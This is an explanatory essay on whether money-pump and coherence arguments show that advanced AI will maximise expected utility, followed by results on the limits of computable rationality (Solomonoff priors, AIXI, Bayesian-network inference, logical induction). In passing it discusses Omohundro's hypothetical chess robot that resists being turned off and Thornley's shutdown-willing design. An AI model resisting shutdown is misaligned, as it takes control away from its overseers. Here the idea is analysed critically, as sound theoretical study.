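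Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, separates the argument into claims that one can check:

- **Exploitability:** an agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) will accept some series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off.
- **Avoidance:** advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that a machine acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

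The first two claims, together with the representation theorem, imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. That conclusion is useful only if the third claim is also true. Bales rejects all three, though he thinks weaker versions are worth defending.

### How a money pump works

A program can easily end up with circular preferences. Suppose a program that buys motors for a factory compares any two on price, reliability and power use, and prefers the motor that is better on at least two of the three.

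| Motor | Price | Reliability | Power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

Motor A beats motor B on price and reliability, B beats motor C on price and power use, and C beats A on reliability and power use. The program owns A when a dealer arrives with B and C. It will pay a penny to exchange any motor for one it prefers.

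1. The dealer offers C in exchange for A and a penny. The program prefers C, so it accepts.
2. He offers B in exchange for C and a penny. It prefers B, so it accepts.
3. He offers A in exchange for B and a penny. It prefers A, so it accepts.

The program has its old motor back and is three pennies poorer. A hundred rounds would cost it $3.

This simple version works only if the program does not look ahead. If it knows that there will be exactly three offers, it can predict that it would accept the last one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A after paying three pennies, while refusing would leave it with C after paying one. It prefers C to A, so it refuses, having paid a penny for something it wanted.

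But looking ahead does not protect the program from a cleverer dealer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a version in which the agent pays at the start. The dealer first offers to go away for a penny. If the program refuses, he offers B for A, and if it refuses that too, he offers C for A. The program reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, since it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with B, and it prefers A to B even after paying a penny, so it pays. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it predicts that it would not. Gustafsson extends the scheme until the agent pays more than a million dollars to keep what it already had.

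Some agents with the preferences in Allais's example, which violate independence, can be exploited in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers a lottery in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, but prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. It owns the first lottery, in which tickets 1 to 33 pay $2,500. An exploiter offers to leave it alone for a dollar. If it refuses, he will wait for the draw and find out only whether the number drawn is 34 or lower. If it is, the agent has a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, which he will offer to buy for $2,400. The agent knows that it would accept. Refusing to pay the dollar is therefore the same as swapping its lottery for the one in which 34 tickets pay $2,400, which it likes less. So it pays a dollar to keep a lottery it could have kept for free.

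One might reply that the agent should plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. Gustafsson objects that the motor program would then have to turn down C at the last offer even though it prefers C to A, all things considered. It could avoid this conflict by changing its preferences to match the plan, but it would then have given up the preferences that were in question.

### The axiom without a money pump

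Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, the axiom that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome for the sake of a better one. Gustafsson's example of a violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar.

Bales shows how much an exploiter could get from such an agent. The agent prefers two bars to one by some margin, so suppose it also prefers two bars less a penny to one bar. It prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, so by transitivity it prefers two bars less a penny to any such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to swap a gamble with a 10% risk of death for two certain bars, and it will pay the same penny if the risk is 1%, 0.1% or one in a billion.

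An expected utility maximiser would stop paying once the risk was small enough. If the difference between two bars and death is worth a million pennies to it, it will pay a penny to remove the risk only when the risk is above one in a million. The agent that violates continuity does use its penny to remove a risk it cares about. Because it has not suffered a certain loss, Bales calls this only "quasi-exploitability".

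Gustafsson thinks that paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in the odds is still a sign of irrationality, though he allows that it may be less obviously irrational than paying for nothing. Bales doubts that machines will avoid such payments. A machine designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it. A swindler who promised infinite value for £100 could not easily exploit the machine, because it would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 could do more for the same end elsewhere.

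One way to repair the argument is to try to show that machines will avoid quasi-exploitation too, but Bales finds this unpromising. Another is to give up continuity and use a model with several utilities in order of priority. In such a model, the candy lover would first minimise the risk of death and count the bars only to break ties. This model allows more kinds of behaviour, so it predicts less. Bales takes most seriously a third option, keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption without claiming that avoiding exploitation requires it.

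That assumption seems reasonable for a machine that trades off costs, such as the pump controller, but it would be a poor one for a machine with an absolute rule against risking lives for money. A designer might want such a rule, and no money pump gives the machine a reason to drop it.

### Agents that cannot compare

Completeness is harder to judge. Agents that violate it can face money pumps, but they may be able to avoid them without changing their preferences. An agent violates completeness if it compares two options and still has no ranking of them. It doesn't have to store a ranking of everything in advance. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which has a method for working out sums but does not store them all.

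An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley's example of indifference is a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills, where adding a dollar to either pot makes the agent prefer that pot. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but still prefer neither when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

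Suppose this agent owns the egg. An exploiter offers the album for the egg, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it loses a dollar for nothing. Its preferences don't require it to accept either trade, whereas the motor program's preferences required it to pay.

Thornley proposes that such agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. An agent that had traded the egg for the album would then refuse to pay a dollar to get the egg back.

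He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead. Suppose the agent turned down the egg to reach a choice between two other things, and the rule now forbids one of them because the agent likes it less than the egg. The rule would force a bad choice only if the agent liked the other one even less. But then the agent would like both less than the egg and, looking ahead, would not have turned the egg down.

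Thornley concludes that the theorems Yudkowsky and others cite do not prove their claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem does show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own standards, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

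In a comment under Thornley's essay, a critic offered a small theorem: if an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences are not circular. The critic noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because such an agent has a price for every exchange. Thornley agreed that it was a theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic shared the doubts about completeness, but thought it unreasonable to expect every informal statement of a theorem to list its assumptions.

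Thornley also suspects that the money pumps for the other axioms fail without completeness, since Gustafsson's arguments for those axioms assume it. That is correct for the full axioms, but Gustafsson's pump against circular preferences does not assume completeness, and neither does the pump against the version of Allais's preferences above. So an agent with incomplete preferences can still be money-pumped if some of the preferences it does have conflict.

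The agent's rule for choosing matters as well. John Wentworth once defended an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that incomplete preferences lead an agent to strategies that are worse by its own standards. Suppose someone offers anchovy to an agent that has mushroom, and will then offer mushroom with extra cheese for the anchovy. The agent refuses the first trade and never gets the cheese. An agent that compared whole plans before starting would see that making both trades leaves it better off. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) presents theorems to show that agents with preferential gaps need not follow such inferior strategies. The dispute has practical consequences because, as Petersen notes, a proposal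 by Thornley for building machines that willingly shut down relies on these gaps.

Gustafsson describes a more elaborate money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. The agent owns the egg, and the exploiter makes up to four offers, making the next one only if the agent refuses the last.

1. He will go away for $1.
2. He will go away for $2.
3. He will exchange the album for the egg.
4. He will exchange the album for the egg and $1.

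Suppose the agent's gap is wide enough that these small sums never settle a comparison between the egg and the album. At the last offer, it might keep the egg or pay $1 for the album. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying $1 for an album it could have had for nothing, with no chance of getting anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent would accept the third offer. At the second offer, then, it is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, with no chance of getting anything it prefers to the egg less $1. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg it could have kept for nothing.

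Thornley's rule would stop this pump at the last offer. An agent that had refused the album when it was free would not then pay $1 for it, so refusing the third offer would carry no risk. Gustafsson answers that a rational agent at the last offer should consider only the options still open to it. The free album is no longer available, so caring about it is like caring about a sunk cost. He concludes that breaking the rule would not be irrational.

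This may be a good answer about what rationality requires, but it is a weaker one about what machines will do. A machine can follow a rule that rationality does not require, and this rule would save it money without ever making it act against its preferences. If developers select for competence, they have no reason to select against the rule.

A better objection to the rule is that an agent that remembers everything it has turned down may come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose the agent chooses between the album and the egg plus a dollar in the morning, and between the egg and the album plus a dollar in the afternoon. If it treats the two choices separately, it may take the album in the morning and the egg in the afternoon. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that the album is worth more than the egg and the second implies the opposite. But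 if the agent remembers turning down the egg plus a dollar, the rule forbids it to take the plain egg later. The more it remembers, the more its choices resemble those of an agent with a complete ranking. A commenter on Petersen's post complained that his proposal merely moves this narrowing of preferences to the start.

So the answer depends on what one wants to explain. Bales wants to model behaviour, and he suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. But an agent that starts afresh with each task can keep the gaps in its preferences indefinitely, and its choices from one task to the next will then not fit a utility function.

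### Would development remove the weakness?

Philosophers usually give money-pump arguments to show what is rational, and for that purpose it does not matter whether anyone will ever exploit the agent. Gustafsson says that preferences are irrational if they lead to exploitation in any possible situation, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck. But someone predicting what machines will be like must consider how likely such situations are.

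Bales agrees that AI systems would face some pressure not to be exploitable. Engineers work to make systems more capable, developers keep the most capable ones, and AI systems may help improve their successors. If exploitability makes a system less competent, each of these will tend to reduce it.

But competition does not always remove circular preferences. Company boards operate under strong commercial pressure, and many still decide by majority vote. Bales describes a board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director may be consistent, but majority voting makes the board's preferences circular, like those of the motor program with its three criteria. Presumably this does companies little harm in practice, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

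Greater intelligence may not bring a machine closer to satisfying the axioms either. Bales cites psychological work according to which many animals come closer than people do, possibly because an agent that notices more differences between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent. This evidence is only suggestive, since a simple animal also has fewer chances to contradict itself, and engineers may correct faults that evolution did not remove.

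Removing every weakness is also less useful than it first appears. The dealer can exploit the motor program only if he knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them, and has motors to trade. He can still cheat a perfectly consistent program by lying about a motor's reliability. Likewise, a better-informed investor can take money from a trader whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Bales suggests that developers might often do better to improve a machine's understanding of finance than to make its preferences more consistent.

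The risk of exploitation depends heavily on who the opponent is. Bales raises the possibility, without settling it, that people might never discover a machine's circular preferences but another AI with access to its code might find them quickly. No opponent is needed if ordinary events offer the same trades, as the roads between Memphis, New York and Chicago do.

A machine might also have a reason not to correct itself. Suppose the motor program, whose preferences are circular, can write a successor that ranks the motors A, B, C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, but the present program prefers C to A and so would consider that exchange a loss. Choosing another ranking would not solve the problem, because any ranking has to leave out at least one of the program's three preferences. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, adds that a machine with limited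 understanding of itself might decide that becoming a maximiser was too dangerous, because it could permanently lose some of its values.

The program would probably do well to give up one preference to stop the losses if it met the dealer every day, but it would have little to gain if it never met him. The computation needed to remove every possible inconsistency is also a reason not to try, and may make doing so impossible.

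For these reasons Bales weakens the claim in several ways. Machines may only come close to being unexploitable, and perhaps only in the situations they meet most often or where someone is likely to exploit them. In 2015 Yudkowsky similarly suggested that highly optimised machines would appear coherent to people. A weak chess player usually cannot predict a strong player's moves, and does best to assume that they will be good. In the same way, people who cannot find a machine's inconsistencies might best describe it as maximising expected utility.

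### When any behaviour maximises something

Even if a machine were certain to maximise expected utility, we could infer nothing about its behaviour without knowing something about its utilities, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are described finely enough.

For example, if we count "motor A before the first trade" and "motor A after the third trade" as different outcomes, we can say that the motor program prefers having C to A after the first trade, B to C after the second, and A to B after the third. Its preferences are then no longer circular, and all three trades maximise its utility. Bales does the same with an apple, a banana and a carrot, and gives a general method of assigning a positive utility to doing exactly what the agent does and zero to everything else. Such a function fits the agent's behaviour perfectly but can't be used to predict it, because,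 as Riley Harris points out in a summary of Bales's paper, nobody can write it down until the agent has acted.

This is also a problem for the claim about exploitability. On the new description, the dealer has sold the program three things that it wanted at three different times, so he has not exploited it. We can say that an agent has paid for nothing only if we have already decided which differences between outcomes count.

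Some fine distinctions between outcomes are reasonable. Gustafsson discusses someone who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences only look circular, because staying at home can be either of two different outcomes to him. It is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome.

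Gustafsson therefore proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. An agent may rationally care about being a coward, but it seems irrational to care whether a motor arrived in the third trade or the first. This proposal restores the money pump, but it relies on a substantial claim about what an agent may rationally care about. That makes the argument less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because a machine might care about things that no rational agent should.

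To predict a machine's behaviour, we need evidence about what it values and believes. We could predict that the pump controller would ignore an alarm at the newer plant because we knew its utilities and had the plant's records. The relay does not maximise the same utilities there, but we could call it a maximiser if we were free to give it a utility for cutting the power after alarms. The claim that something maximises expected utility has content only if some behaviour would prove it false.

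Bales considers two ways to find such restrictions. If future AI comes from methods like today's, studying current training methods may show what goals they tend to produce. There may also be general reasons to expect relatively simple utility functions, for example because they are easier to compute. He adds that we need to restrict the machine's credences too, perhaps by assuming that an advanced machine's beliefs roughly follow its evidence, because otherwise an odd belief could explain any odd choice.

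Omohundro's example of the chess robot depends mostly on these assumptions. A robot that values the total number of games it will ever win has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would win fewer games. If it values only winning the current game, it has no such reason once that game is over, though it still maximises expected utility. The alarming prediction comes from a goal with no limits of time or place, which a machine does not acquire just by avoiding exploitation. The critic who debated Thornley similarly said that an argument for danger from AI cannot rest on coherence theorems alone and must also explain why AI would pursue goals. He thought there were plausible arguments that it would, and Thornley agreed.

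Harris asks whether expected utility still adds anything once we have assumed all this about a machine's goals. It does if the machine has to weigh risks, as the pump controller does, since a list of its goals would not determine its choice. But for some questions, such as whether a machine will try to gain more resources, rough knowledge of its goals may be enough. Bales recommends using expected utility alongside other models, including game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

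### How much of the argument survives

The exploitation argument gives a reason to expect pressure towards consistency, but how much depends on the kind of inconsistency. A program that buys motors every day will probably not keep its circular preferences for long if the company checks its spending, because the losses will appear in the accounts. There is much less reason to expect a machine to lose its preferential gaps, since a simple rule can protect it from paying for nothing, and less reason still to expect it to give up an absolute prohibition, which violates continuity without leading to any certain loss.

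A highly capable machine could therefore be consistent about the trades it often makes, have no ranking for some pairs of options, and refuse certain risks no matter what it was offered in return. It would not be an expected utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and the threat of exploitation would give the machine and its developers little reason to change its preferences.

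## Can any computer do what ideal decision theory demands?

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that no computer could remove every inconsistency from a machine's credences and preferences, even if its developers wanted that. An ideal agent has to start from suitable credences, work out everything that follows from them, and predict other agents who are doing the same. Each stage presents a different obstacle. Some obstacles hold for any computer anyone could build, but others only rule out fast methods for the hardest cases.

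### A prior over every program

The pump controller's credence of 0.2 presumably came from a record of earlier pumps. A machine in an unfamiliar world would have no such record, so it would need a prior, meaning a set of credences to start from before any evidence arrives. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed one that would do for any world. He wrote the machine's observations as a string of 0s and 1s, treated every computer program as a hypothesis about that string, and gave shorter programs more weight:

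weight of a program = 1 ÷ 2ⁿ, where n is its length in bits

A program of 10 bits therefore has eight times the weight of a program of 13 bits. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. After each observation, the machine discards the programs that predicted something else, and the weights of the remaining programs determine its credences about the next bit.

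This method would predict extremely well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem that when some program generates the observations without any randomness, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. That length depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant.

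In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, chooses an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, then repeats. It spreads its credences over all computable environments in the same way, ruling none out, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is therefore an expected utility maximiser whose utility is reward.

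No program can run Solomonoff's predictor, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose a program S calculates which next bit the prior makes more probable.
2. Write a second program that runs S on everything it has printed so far, and then prints the opposite bit.
3. S is now wrong about the second program's output every single time.
4. But the theorem allows only a limited number of errors on the output of any program, so S cannot exist.

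A computer can still try to approximate the prior by running many programs at once and adding up the weights of those that have matched the observations. But it cannot determine how close its approximation is, because a short program with a large weight may still be running. Suppose the matching programs that predict 0 next have a total weight of 0.03 and those that predict 1 have 0.01, so the credence in 0 is 0.75. If a four-bit program with a weight of 0.0625 then prints the same observations followed by a 1, the credence in 0 falls to 0.29. Turing's work implies that no general method can determine in advance whether such a program will ever print anything. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI is also uncomputable.

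This is less damaging to machine rationality than it sounds, because the probability axioms require coherent credences but not a prior that covers every computable world. A controller that has credences only about "cracked" and "sound" can be coherent and calculate them in microseconds. The proof rules out a program that is coherent and also gives non-zero credence to every pattern that a program could generate. For any program we write, a second program can keep printing the bit to which the first gives less credence, and the first program's credence in that whole sequence will shrink towards zero.

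### When the prior is bad

Unlimited computing power would not be enough either. Changing the programming language makes little difference to Solomonoff's predictor, but Leike and Hutter show that it can ruin AIXI. They construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, where a policy is a rule that determines what to do after any history.

Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a certain policy predicts correctly only a third of the time. The dogmatic prior assigns about 91% credence to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows this policy but gives no further reward once it deviates, and the remaining 9% to the ordinary mixture of environments. While AIXI follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the 91%. Deviating has an expected reward of at most 0.09 per step, because it can bring a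 reward only if the first hypothesis is false, whereas following the policy yields about 0.33. AIXI therefore follows the policy forever, although it could get 0.5 per step on average by tossing a coin.

This agent's credences and choices are coherent. It resembles the machine that is almost certain of dry weather in a monsoon, except that that machine would soon see the rain, while AIXI never sees the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter also describe a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers every policy equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports another, which prevents AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

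Measuring how well an agent does on average does not exclude such priors, because the measure also needs a prior. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed to define intelligence as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI can score close to the minimum under one choice of that prior, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum under another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

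Exploration can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence in it, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would eventually test the threat. However, AIXI already explores whenever its credences give exploration the highest expected utility, so exploring more would mean choosing actions with lower expected utility. One exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which may be acceptable in a game but not in a power station.

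### Too many combinations

Most machines have a more ordinary problem, which is limited memory. Suppose a computer controls 30 pumps in a factory, each either cracked or sound, and cracks in one make cracks in others more likely. To have a credence in every combination, the computer needs a full joint distribution, a table with 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries. Each new pump doubles the table, so a computer with a thousand times the memory could handle only about ten more pumps.

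Engineers avoid the table by using a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly influences. If no pump has more than three direct influences, each pump needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of its influences' states. Thirty pumps then need at most 240 numbers instead of a billion. The controller can easily store its credences in this form, but working out what they imply may be very hard.

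Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems, including many scheduling problems and logical puzzles, for which nobody has ever found one. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. Cooper's proof turns a logical puzzle into a network:

1. Take a formula such as "(A or B) and (not-A or C)". The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the letters makes the whole formula true.
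2. Give each letter a variable in the network that is true with probability 0.5.
3. Add a variable for each bracket, which is true if and only if the bracket is true, and further variables that combine the brackets into a final one for the whole formula.
4. Calculate the probability that the final variable is true. It equals the share of assignments that make the formula true, so it is above zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

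In this example, four of the eight assignments work, so the probability is 0.5. With 30 letters there are over a billion assignments, and possibly only one of them works.

An approximate answer would be enough for most purposes, but guaranteeing one can be just as hard. Dagum and Chavez note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (1993) that even deciding whether a probability is above zero is NP-hard. So no fast method can guarantee an estimate even within a factor of two, unless NP-hard problems turn out to have fast solutions.

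A looser guarantee, such as an error of less than 0.5, does not help once the machine has to take evidence into account. Suppose a program could estimate the probability that A is true, given that the formula is true, with an error below 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has A true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so some solution has A false. The program could set A accordingly, then do the same for B and each remaining letter until it had a solution. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states the general result that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard, even with a single piece of evidence.

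These results concern the worst case, and inference in many real networks is much easier. Dagum and Luby's proof relies on networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) notes that they also found a fast randomised method for networks without such extreme probabilities, and that inference is tractable in networks whose structure is close enough to a tree.

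The pump example shows why extreme probabilities matter. A controller could simulate a thousand pumps, keep the runs in which the alarm sounds, and count the cracks among them. The share of cracks would be close to the credence that Bayes' rule gives. But if the evidence occurred only once in a billion runs, the controller would probably have no runs left to count.

A machine can also sometimes act well without calculating probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, on reasonable assumptions, a computer can quickly draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot quickly calculate. A decision also rarely needs an exact probability. The pump controller should shut down at any credence above 0.15, so it can stop calculating once it knows the answer lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Intractability is therefore a serious objection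 to a machine that must get every inference right, but a much weaker one to a machine that usually has to get a few decisions right.

### Theorems nobody has proved

The probability axioms require an agent to give every logical truth a credence of 1, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. It is a strange requirement, because even excellent mathematicians are unsure about some mathematical claims. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, states that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved or refuted it, and a mathematician might reasonably give it a credence of 0.95. But an ideal agent who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must give the conjecture a credence of 1 if it follows from them, and 0 if they refute it. The mathematician's 0.95 is coherent only if the axioms leave the question open.

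A bookmaker with a proof of the conjecture could buy a bet on it from the mathematician for 0.95 and be certain of collecting 1. This is a Dutch book, but the mathematician's only fault was not knowing a proof.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that Bayes' rule doesn't help a reasoner learn from a mathematical proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a result about the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture. But an ideal agent would already have been certain of Zhang's theorem, and so could not have learned anything from his proof.

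The philosopher Ian Hacking responded in 1967 by relaxing the requirement. If A implies B, coherence normally requires at least as much credence in B as in A. Hacking lets an agent break this rule until it has worked out that A implies B. The mathematician's 0.95 is then acceptable, and the bookmaker's profit only shows that the bookmaker knew more.

This is a sensible account of what we can blame an agent for, but it leaves too much open. Suppose an agent has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π. It knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so its ten credences should add up to 1. But the relaxed rule allows it to give 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues make the general objection that Hacking's approach does not determine what an agent's credences should be before it finds a proof.

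Their own answer adapts the Dutch book. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price each day is the reasoner's credence in that statement. A separate process slowly publishes theorems, and traders buy and sell at the listed prices. Each trader is a program whose running time can grow only moderately (polynomially) as the days pass.

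A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then and makes 50 cents every day after that, without end. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Unlike the Dutch book theorem, it lets the reasoner lose a limited amount of money to such a trader.

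Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. Each day, the program combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, with a budget for each and less weight for those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit. The large trader could exploit the market if any trader on the list could, so these prices prevent all of them from exploiting it.

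If a reasoner meets this criterion, its credences converge over time and become fully coherent in the limit. It also learns to predict facts before it can prove them. If a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, for example, the reasoner learns to expect this for new inputs long before it could run the program on them. If the later digits of π are hard to predict, its credence that a given late digit is a 7 approaches 10%, so the criterion rules out the agent with a credence of 0.91.

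Garrabrant and colleagues call their reasoner's running time "abysmal", and the reasoner has no way to focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. No program can even calculate how long the reasoner will take to bring its credence in a theorem close to 1. A program that could do so could also decide whether any given statement is provable, by searching for a proof and giving up if the credence was still low after the calculated time. Earlier work on computation had shown that no program can decide this.

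Some ideals cannot be approached even in this gradual way. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate a reasoner that becomes certain of a generalisation as it checks more and more cases, is never certain of anything without proof, and is at least weakly coherent. The logical inductor lacks the first of these properties.

### Predicting a predictor

Credences about other agents raise another difficulty. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, commonly assume that rational players can work out what other rational players will do. The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that computing machines cannot always do this.

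Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program that shows heads or tails. Ann wins if the two match, Bob wins if they differ, and each program can read the other's code. If each program tries to predict the other in the obvious way, by running it, Ann's program will run Bob's, which will run Ann's, and so on, and neither will ever make a move.

A better prediction method would not solve the problem. Bob could write a program that works out what Ann's program will predict and then shows the other side, much as the engineer in Turing's argument built a machine to do the opposite of what M predicted.

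This proves that no machine can predict every possible opponent, but two particular machines may still be able to predict each other. A program that always shows heads, for example, is easy to predict. Ann's program can also assign a credence to heads instead of making a definite prediction. If Bob's program tosses a fair coin, the right credence is 0.5, and more computation wouldn't improve it.

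Logical inductors deal with a similar puzzle in much the same way. Consider a statement that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy shares in it below that price, because the shares will pay out, and sell at 50 cents or more, because they will be worthless. No price is stable if traders can switch abruptly from buying to selling. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so there is always a price at which they neither buy nor sell. For this statement, that price ends up very close to 50 cents.

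AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Two AIXIs would therefore each lack a true hypothesis about the other. This is one instance of a wider problem for agents that are part of the world they model.

### Marwala's argument

Marwala (2018) makes the best-known short argument that machines cannot be rational, and he uses none of these theorems. In *The limit of artificial intelligence*, he argues that machines can be logical "but never fully rational" because their information is incomplete, their models of the world are wrong, and in most practical problems they can never know that they have found the best option. He adds that machines can still be more rational than people.

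Decision theory doesn't require complete information, and it exists largely because agents lack it. An agent that knew everything would have no use for probabilities. The pump controller was rational to shut down on a credence of 0.2, even without establishing whether that particular pump was cracked. Marwala (2019), in *Relative rationality*, instead defines unbounded rationality as deciding with perfect information and a perfect brain. Unsurprisingly, no machine meets that definition.

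He also writes that a rational machine should use all the available information. That is closer to a real requirement, but gathering information has a cost. The sensor reduced the expected loss from 15 to 5.9 per pump, so it is worth up to 9.1 per pump. If a reading cost more, a rational machine would do without it.

The premise about models comes from the statistician George Box, who said that all models are wrong. Marwala infers that decisions based on them cannot be rational, because "A wrong premise cannot result in a rational outcome!" But a person who takes an umbrella because of a mistaken forecast has not reasoned badly, and a machine can allow for error by dividing its credence among several models. A real problem arises when the truth lies outside every model the machine has considered, because Bayes' rule can only move credence among those models. Even then, the machine needs better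 hypotheses, but it may be reasoning faultlessly with the ones it has.

His point about optimisation is better. He contrasts convex problems, where a search that can no longer improve its answer has found the best one, with non-convex problems, where it may only have found an answer better than those nearby. But he overstates the difficulty when he says we can never know whether we have found the best option in a non-convex problem. A machine with 20 options can compare them all, and for many larger problems there are methods that rule out whole regions by proving they contain nothing better. These methods can take impossibly long, so in practice we often won't know.

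Decision theory's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, and a machine can follow it without proving that its choice is the best one. But an ideal agent would have the proof, since it would be certain of every mathematical truth. So Marwala's third premise does describe something that the ideal requires and real machines lack. They lack it because their computation is limited, which the theorems on intractability and logical omniscience establish more rigorously than his argument does.

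His two conclusions are compatible if rationality comes in degrees, just as one ruler can be straighter than another though neither is perfectly straight. He sometimes treats rationality this way, as when he says that a decision is less rational the more wrong the model is. But if no wrong model can lead to a rational decision, then people and machines both fail completely and neither is more rational than the other. His conclusions therefore require rationality to come in degrees, which makes "never fully rational" a much milder verdict than it first appears.

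Marwala would also need a way to measure degrees of rationality, and evidence that machines are more rational than people. He mainly argues that machines can handle more data than people and that computers keep getting faster. Das (2022), in *Rationality in current era*, a survey of such claims, describes a similar argument and notes that it lacks a rigorous proof. Speed alone is not enough. Marwala says that processing power doubles every year, but at that rate a controller that relied on a full joint distribution could handle only one more pump each year. Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI with a dogmatic prior does worse than a coin flip.

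### Can an unreachable ideal be a standard?

Many philosophers hold that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. If so, we should not call a machine irrational because it is unsure of the twin prime conjecture. But we can use a standard to compare agents without blaming any of them for failing to meet it. For example, no person plays perfect chess, but we can often prove that one move wins and another loses.

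The ideal has also helped people design methods that computers can run. Garrabrant and colleagues noted that Solomonoff's predictor consults many experts, rewards the accurate ones and penalises complexity, and that practical methods built on the same idea often predict very well. They hoped logical induction would prove useful in the same way, but had not tested this.

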